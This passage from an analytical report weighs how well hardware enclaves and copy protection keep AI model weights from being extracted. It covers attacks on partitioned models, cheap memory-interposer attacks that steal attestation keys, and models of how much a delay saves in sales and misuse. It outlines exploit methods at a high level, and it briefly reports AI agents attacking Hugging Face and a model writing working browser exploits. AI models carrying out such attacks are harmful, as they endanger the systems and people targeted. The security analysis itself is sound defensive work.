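Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one Llama 3 layer in about six minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. They tested the attack on a simulation of the scheme and assumed that its designers would reuse masks for speed. A TEE large enough to hold the whole model wouldn't need to share the work, so this attack wouldn't apply.

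### Newer defences

TEESlice, a design proposed by Zhang and colleagues, divides the model differently. It leaves a public model unchanged on the graphics chip and puts all the private training into small additions that stay in the TEE, so the exposed part contains nothing secret. This suits a company that adapts someone else's open model, but doesn't help a developer whose whole model is private.

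Wang, Dong and colleagues designed ArrowCloak to hide the directions that ArrowMatch uses. ArrowCloak adds a multiple of a secret column to every column of the weights. For example, adding (5, −2) turns (3.1, 4.0) into (8.1, 2.0), which points in a very different direction. The TEE can remove the secret column's effect with relatively little computation. *LoRO* (Xiong and colleagues, 2025) also disguises the weights with masks, which the TEE builds from a small set of secret numbers.

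| Defence | Thief's accuracy, compared with seeing answers only | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|
| TEESlice | 1.23× | Over 10 times less computation in the TEE than other partitions |
| ArrowCloak | 1.10× | 2.83 times faster than a whole model in SGX |
| LoRO | 0.94× | 1.49 times normal running time, against 112 times for a whole model in a TEE |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the studies used different models and hardware. In the largest ArrowCloak test, an answer took 6.4 seconds, compared with 23.3 seconds when the whole model ran in the TEE and 4.3 seconds when it was partitioned without disguising the weights.

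All these results come from the defences' own designers, and several earlier defences also looked good until someone tried a better attack. LoRO reuses its small set of secret numbers across the model's layers. Reuse of secrets was the flaw in the masks that Saini and colleagues attacked, though this doesn't show that LoRO is vulnerable too. ArrowCloak's designers suggest changing its secret numbers periodically, but this might sometimes help a thief, because Zhou and colleagues' attack used several disguised versions of the same model.

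Designers are still looking for a good compromise between security and speed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AegisGuard*, move some of the less sensitive private additions out of the TEE because communicating with it takes too long. Wang, Guan and colleagues, in *SLIM*, describe existing disguises as either slow or insecure and offer another design.

### Reading a server's memory

A model does not have to be divided on a server, because TEEs such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP can protect a whole virtual machine with many gigabytes of memory. Nvidia sells data-centre graphics chips with similar protection. Three attacks in 2025 showed that someone with access to the inside of a server can defeat these TEEs cheaply.

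The attackers put an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its slot. The processor encrypts everything it sends to memory, but *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the same data at the same address produces the same encrypted result until the key changes. An attacker who knows that the processor has just stored a 0 and sees the encrypted result can recognise a 0 whenever that result reappears at that address. The attacker can gradually build a dictionary of such values without breaking the cipher.

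| Attack | Memory type | Equipment cost | What the attackers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Access to SGX-protected data, an Intel key used for attestation, and false AMD attestations |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Up to about $1,000 | SGX attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys for SGX and TDX, and signing keys from an AMD-protected virtual machine |

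Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the first two attacks at $50 to $1,000. WireTap's interposer only reads memory traffic, and Intel says its makers used the dictionary method. Battering RAM's interposer alters addresses so that two of them lead to the same place in memory, which lets an attacker reach protected data through an address the processor allows them to use. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, says this is possible with limited physical access to the motherboard.

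In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended the dictionary method to DDR5, the newer type of memory. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues used second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. They watched Intel's attestation program sign a statement using a nonce, the kind of secret number that gave away so many signing keys in the WhibOx contests. The program repeatedly chose entries from a table according to the nonce's bits, and they could recognise which encrypted entry it had chosen.

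They could use the resulting key to sign attestations for programs running outside any TEE, and Intel's system gave these attestations its highest level of trust. They could also pass off an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own. A developer who followed the four delivery steps would therefore have sent its weights to an unprotected machine. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the attack takes about 15 minutes, while an account quoted by Schneier (2025) gives three minutes.

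### Outside the threat model

Intel and AMD consider all three attacks outside the range of threats their products are meant to resist. AMD plans no fix for TEE.fail, according to its notice *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel has said that it can't repair the memory encryption with a microcode update, which changes some of a processor's internal instructions. SecurityWeek reports that Intel urged customers to protect their machines physically and mentioned a feature of some Xeon processors that may offer more protection against Battering RAM.

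The companies had stated this exclusion before the attacks, so they didn't break a promise. Schneier objects that secure enclaves, another name for this type of protection, are supposed to guard against physical access. Both positions make sense, but for different customers. A hospital that rents a server mostly fears hackers, other tenants and dishonest administrators, few of whom will ever open the machine. A developer who sends a model to a customer's PC has to fear the customer, who can open the machine at any time. TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel, which is a serious obstacle for an outsider but a small one for a determined owner.

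Intel's older SGX for consumer PCs protected memory better. It changed the encryption on every write, so identical data no longer looked identical. *TEE Anchor* notes that Intel discontinued this version, partly for performance reasons. Chuang and colleagues explain that the newer, weaker design helped raise the limit on encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. That design therefore has room for a large language model, but its memory is easier to read.

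These attacks don't transfer directly to phones, whose memory is usually soldered and has no slot for an interposer. But TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory, so someone who managed to connect to a phone's memory could read it without a dictionary.

### A partner's server room and a customer's desk

A business partner's data centre can provide the physical protection that chipmakers leave to their customers. The partner can lock the server cages, record who enters and require two people to be present during repairs. The developer can inspect the site and sue the partner if its staff tamper with a machine.

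The developer can also restrict delivery to particular processors. Chuang and colleagues recommend a list of individual processors in secure places, and some blockchain projects have begun to introduce one. *TEE Anchor* similarly proposes that an organisation vouch for the machines it looks after. Someone who extracted a key from a second-hand server at home then couldn't use it to obtain the model, because that server wouldn't be on the list.

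This could have prevented a leak like Miqu's, in which a customer's employee had access to the weights file and posted it. If the weights had been in a TEE, an employee without physical access to the server would have had to exploit a software flaw to copy them. An employee with physical access might still have succeeded, and the list only works if someone notices when a server is removed from the building.

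None of this is practical for a million consumer devices. The developer can list the devices' processors, but can learn from the list only who bought them. Any buyer can take a device apart in private, and the developer can't tell whether an owner is attacking a phone or has just switched it off.

### One successful attempt

The best case for hardware protection assumes a better TEE than the ones in these attacks. Each device has its own key, no known software flaw reveals it, and a physical attack takes expert work and often destroys the device. Nobody can then publish a program that extracts the model from every phone. This stops casual copying, which most hardened apps can't do, and the developer can withhold later models from devices whose keys it knows have leaked. Good hardware can resist attack for a long time, as the original Xbox One's boot ROM did for over 12 years.

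Per-device keys make it more expensive to copy a model from a second device, but a thief only needs to succeed on one. If each attempt costs $20,000 in labour and ruined phones and one in ten succeeds, the thief will spend $200,000 on average. A company that would otherwise spend $5 million training a similar model would save $4.8 million.

The number of protected devices hardly affects this calculation, because the thief can buy ten phones whether the developer has sold a thousand or a million. The same $20,000 attempt is harder to repeat in a partner's server room, because the thief would have to get past the guards ten times and the partner would probably notice nine broken servers.

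## Whether delaying extraction is a sensible goal for model weights

Even if a patient owner can probably extract a model from their device eventually, its developer can still hope that the copy comes too late to matter. Game publishers pay for Denuvo for this reason. Delaying extraction could also work for model weights if they lose their value quickly, but it is much less effective against misuse.

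### What a delay saves

Suppose a leak on the day of release would cost the developer $10 million in lost sales, and this possible loss halves every h weeks. A delay of D weeks then saves the following share of the loss:

```
1 − 2^(−D/h)
```

If h is 4 weeks, a 12-week delay halves the loss three times, from $10 million to $1.25 million, a saving of 87.5%. If h is 17 weeks, the same delay reduces the loss only to about $6.1 million, a saving of about 39%. These figures are illustrative, since nobody seems to have measured h for a model on users' devices. For games, an h of two and a half weeks fits Volckmann's results, and at that rate a 12-week delay saves 96%.

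To prevent 90% of the loss, the protection has to last about 3.3 times h. That is 13 weeks if h is 4 weeks, and 56 weeks if h is 17 weeks.

Steady halving may also be the wrong pattern for some models. A game sells fastest at launch, whereas a phone's built-in assistant may earn its maker about the same amount every week until a new version replaces it. If the assistant has a 52-week life, a 12-week delay avoids 12/52 of the loss, or 23%.

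### A small chance of a break on the first day

The developer doesn't know D in advance. If someone extracts the model on the first day with probability q, and the protection otherwise lasts D weeks, the expected saving is (1 − q) × (1 − 2^(−D/h)). The table compares three possibilities.

| When the break comes | Expected saving if h = 4 | Expected saving if h = 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly in week 12 | 87.5% | 39% |
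| 10% chance of day one, otherwise week 12 | 79% | 35% |
| 50% chance of day one, otherwise week 24 | 49% | 31% |

An even chance of no delay or a 24-week delay averages 12 weeks but saves much less than a guaranteed 12-week delay. Most of the value is in the early weeks, so the chance of 12 extra weeks doesn't make up for the equal chance of losing everything. The difference is larger when h is 4, so a developer that depends on a short launch window stands to lose the most from an early break.

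Removing a small risk of an early break can help as much as a large improvement in the protection. If h is 4 and there is a 10% chance of a day-one break, removing that chance would raise the expected saving by about 9 percentage points. Doubling the delay in the other 90% of cases, from 12 weeks to 24, would raise it by about 10. The developer also can't assume the risk will stay at 10%, as Denuvo's customers found in 2026.

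### How fast leading models age

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Four months is about 17 weeks, the larger value of h used above.

The lag may be longer than four months. Epoch AI got that figure by treating an open model as having caught up if the older closed model was not significantly better. When it required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the frontier's recent pace. Epoch AI also says it may have understated the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the closed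 laboratories don't always release their best models. But the GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used a different index and found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older.

Leading models lose first place faster than that. Epoch AI counted 17 leaders between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. GPT-4, the leader before them, lasted 352 days. Seven weeks is probably too short an estimate of h, because Epoch AI counted even a tiny increase in the top score as a change of leader, and a model slightly behind its newest rival may keep most of its customers.

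Prices may be a better guide. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given level of performance on several kinds of benchmark falls by a factor of five to ten each year, which means it halves about every 16 to 22 weeks. If customers will pay for a model only what its cheapest equivalent costs, the model's value should fall at about the same rate.

| Measure of ageing | Weeks | Saving from a 12-week delay if h has this value |
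|---|---|---|
| Median time as the leading model | 7 | 70% |
| Halving of price, at tenfold a year | 16 | 41% |
| Lag of open models | 17 | 39% |
| Halving of price, at fivefold a year | 22 | 31% |
| Lag of open models, stricter test | 26 | 27% |

Only the halving of prices is a half-life. If every customer switched as soon as an equally good free model appeared, the developer would have no sales left to lose after 17 weeks. In practice, some customers stay because the paid model works well with their other software or because they want support. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that the newest open models can do many of the coding tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion, so a company's sales don't necessarily collapse when it has a capable free rival.

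### Small models with free rivals

Epoch AI's figures describe the most capable models, which run in data centres. A model on a phone competes with others that fit on a phone, some of which are already free when it goes on sale. Google gives away Gemma 4 E4B, for example. The investor Tunguz claims that it matches GPT-4o, OpenAI's best-known model of 2024, but his comparison relies on a single programming test. The evidence is better for PCs, where Epoch AI found that open models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models within about a year of their release. A company that puts a small general-purpose model on PCs therefore faces free competitors that are at most about a year behind the best models, which its own model probably trails by a wide margin too.

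If the free rival is just as good, a leak costs the developer very little, so even a long delay is worth little. With h at 17, a 12-week delay saves $3.9 million if an immediate leak would cost $10 million. If an immediate leak would cost $200,000, the same delay saves only $78,000, which might not cover the cost of adding the protection.

A short delay does little to protect specialised models that lose value slowly. A model that a medical company trained on its own collection of scans may have no free rival for years, because nobody else has the data. If its value halves only every two years, 12 weeks of protection prevents about 8% of the loss. The company would need protection that lasted for years, or it would have to keep the model on a server.

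Short delays are thus most useful for a model that is clearly better than the free ones at release but will soon fall behind them. A new phone assistant might use such a model, though its maker should compare it with free models of the same size before paying for protection.

### Harm that continues after sales fall

A model that can find security flaws in old hospital software will still be able to find them even after nobody would pay for the model. Suppose an extracted model would add the same amount of harm every week for three years (156 weeks). A 12-week delay would prevent 12/156, or about 8%, of that harm. Preventing half would require protection that lasts a year and a half.

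This calculation exaggerates the leak's effect if criminals could soon have used a free model instead. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, compares the hacking abilities of free, open-weight models and closed ones. The models were tested on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and on a simulated attack on a company network that takes a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In the network attack, it got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

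CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best models in hacking ability as of October 2026. These results are compatible, because a model can be much weaker than today's best and still equal the best of six months ago.

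If open models catch up with the leaked model after L weeks, the leak adds no further harm after that. Delaying extraction by D weeks, where D is less than L, prevents D/L of the harm the leak would have added.

| When open models catch up | Share of the added harm that a 12-week delay prevents |
|---|---|
| After 17 weeks | 71% |
| After 30 weeks | 40% |
| After 52 weeks | 23% |
| Not within three years | 8% |

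A high percentage in this table means that the leak makes less difference because other models will soon do the same harm, which isn't good news for the public. The developer also can't be sure which row applies. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. A leak may also help other developers catch up sooner, since they can train their models on the leaked model's answers.

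Extracting the small general models on most phones would probably add little to what criminals can already do. Someone who wants help with hacking can rent a server and run a much larger open model. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its network attack test cost $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, although DeepSeek's model got less far. Extraction is a more serious worry for a leading model on a partner's server, or for a small model with specialist skills in a dangerous field.

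### Using the delay to prepare

Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* gives a reason to value even a temporary delay. She calls the time between a dangerous capability first appearing in a model and becoming widely available an "adaptation buffer". During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For example, power grid operators can improve their security, and governments can stockpile protective equipment or tighten checks on companies that make DNA to order.

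Toner distinguishes two kinds of policy goal. A government may want to know who has the best models in the world, which will remain expensive to train. Or it may want to keep a fixed capability, such as helping a beginner attack the power grid, away from criminals. She thinks the second goal gets steadily harder because the cost of reproducing a fixed capability falls so fast. Trying to restrict such a capability forever would require increasingly invasive controls and would still fail. But she supports limited measures that delay its spread, provided people use the time.

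*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling which models people develop and obtain becomes less feasible as more companies build them, and that it blocks useful applications as well as harmful ones. The paper therefore also recommends reducing the damage a capability does once it has spread.

A 12-week delay can prevent more than 8% of the harm from a leaked model if people are preparing defences. Suppose the model does one unit of harm a week until defences are ready, 26 weeks after its release, and 0.2 units a week after that. If it leaks on the day of release, it does 26 + 130 × 0.2 = 52 units of harm over three years. A 12-week delay prevents 12 of those units, or 23%, and a delay that lasts until the defences are ready prevents half. If nobody improves the defences, a 12-week delay prevents only 8% of the harm.

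The time gained by delaying extraction may be too short. Toner accepts that the necessary changes could be very hard to make, or that a new technique could suddenly make widely available models much better at hacking. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, a critic of open releases, who thinks attackers move faster than defenders because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. But defenders can use open models too. The same article mentions that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it.

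Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received them. Firefox's developers publish their code changes before they ship the update, and the changes show where the flaw was. The model produced attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. A defender who expects several months to prepare may therefore have to plan for a few dangerous days in that period, when a fix is public but users don't have it yet.

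A developer that wants to give defenders time can keep the model on its own servers for another six months before releasing the device version. This is more reliable than copy protection because the model can't leak from customers' devices before it reaches them, whereas protection expected to last six months might fail on the first day. Defenders could use the model through the developer's servers in the meantime. The developer gives up six months of device sales, so it has to care enough about the harm to accept this.

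### Muffett, RAND and Irdeto

In *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, Alec Muffett argues that securing weights is a waste of time, even for developers who keep them on servers. He compares weights to the source code of Unix, AT&T's operating system. AT&T licensed the code to universities under strict legal terms, but people largely ignored these terms, and enthusiasts privately shared copies. This lasted from about 1975 to 1995, when Linux, a free alternative, became good enough for most purposes. Most versions of Unix then died out or survived in small markets. Muffett concludes that companies should publish their work and stay ahead by improving it faster than their rivals.

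His example supports the view that secrets of this kind eventually lose their commercial value. It is weaker evidence that protecting them was pointless, because by his account Linux took about 20 years to replace Unix, and AT&T could earn money from licences in that time. Open AI models have caught up much faster, which helps his case. But the Unix comparison doesn't answer the worry about misuse, because a criminal with the Unix source code in 1985 could not have used it to attack power grids.

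Muffett was responding to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which takes almost the opposite position. After interviewing 32 experts, the researchers concluded that companies will have to protect their most capable models much better as those models become more dangerous. They set out five levels of security, from stopping amateurs (level 1) to stopping the best-equipped governments (level 5). According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, one of the researchers, Dan Lahav, runs a security company. He may benefit if AI companies spend more on security, though this doesn't make the advice wrong.

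RAND's advice is hard to reconcile with shipping important weights to users. Even to meet its benchmark for level 2, which should stop most opportunistic professionals, companies must keep weights only on servers and not on local devices. RAND also recommends keeping all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems. Its framework does cover models that another organisation runs on its own premises, so a business partner could in principle meet the requirements, though a million customers could not.

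But RAND doesn't claim that every model needs this much protection. It considers large models that people use over the internet, and excludes those whose weights aren't critical to secure. It also sees no value in securing individual copies of a model that is already public. A developer could accept all of RAND's advice and still put a harmless 4 GB model on users' laptops.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a later RAND publication, applies the same framework to research ideas, such as a better way to train a model. It leaves organisations to weigh an idea's value and potential for misuse against the cost of protecting it. It describes ideas as harder to contain than weights because a company can keep weights in one place, while ideas exist in documents, conversations and people's memories. A developer that sends its weights to every customer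 gives up the advantage of keeping them in one place.

Denuvo's owner, Irdeto, takes a third position, in which it has a commercial interest. It claims that its product prevents a model from running on unauthorised machines even if someone has copied or reverse-engineered the file. According to Irdeto's *AI model protection to enable digital rights management*, the product does this by tying the model to particular processors, security chips and operating system versions, and it can also limit how long or how often a customer uses the model. Irdeto markets the product for phones, cars and medical devices, and for military equipment containing classified models.

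The product page gives no measurements of how long the protection lasts against a capable attacker. Irdeto's experience with games is relevant but not entirely reassuring, because the 2026 bypasses falsified the kind of hardware readings that tie a program to one machine. The licensing features could still help a company that sells to hospitals or carmakers. These customers sign contracts and are unlikely to run pirated software, so the company mainly needs to stop them from installing more copies than they paid for. A classified model on equipment that an enemy might capture, the case that worried Kerckhoffs, is much harder to protect.

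### When delay is enough

A developer can reasonably settle for delay under these conditions:

- a leak would mainly cost it sales, and most of that loss would fall within a few months of release;
- its model is clearly better than the free ones that run on the same devices;
- the expected saving is greater than the cost of the protection, including slower answers and the customers it locks out;
- the business could survive a break on the first day.

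For example, if an immediate leak would cost $10 million, h is 17 weeks, and there is a 10% chance of a day-one break, protection that otherwise lasts 12 weeks saves about $3.5 million on average, so it is worth buying for $1 million. If good free models reduce the cost of an immediate leak to $500,000, the same protection saves only about $174,000 and isn't worth $1 million.

If the main worry is misuse, the developer should ask whether it would still ship the model if the weights would become public the same day. Suppose the device version would earn $50 million, and a public copy would add $500 million of harm, spread evenly over three years. Delaying extraction by 12 weeks would reduce the harm only to about $460 million. If open models catch up after 30 weeks, an immediate leak would add about $96 million of harm, and the delay would reduce this to $58 million, which is still more than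 the device version would earn. The developer would do better to wait until open models have caught up, ship a weaker model, or keep this one on its servers.

This test can be too strict when extraction is unlikely. If the chance of a leak over three years were 5%, the expected harm in the example would be $25 million even with no catching up, and shipping would look worthwhile. A developer might be able to defend that estimate for ten guarded servers at a partner it knows well, but would struggle to defend it for a million phones that anyone can buy. If the possible harm includes large numbers of deaths, a 5% chance may be far too high even for a partner's guarded servers.
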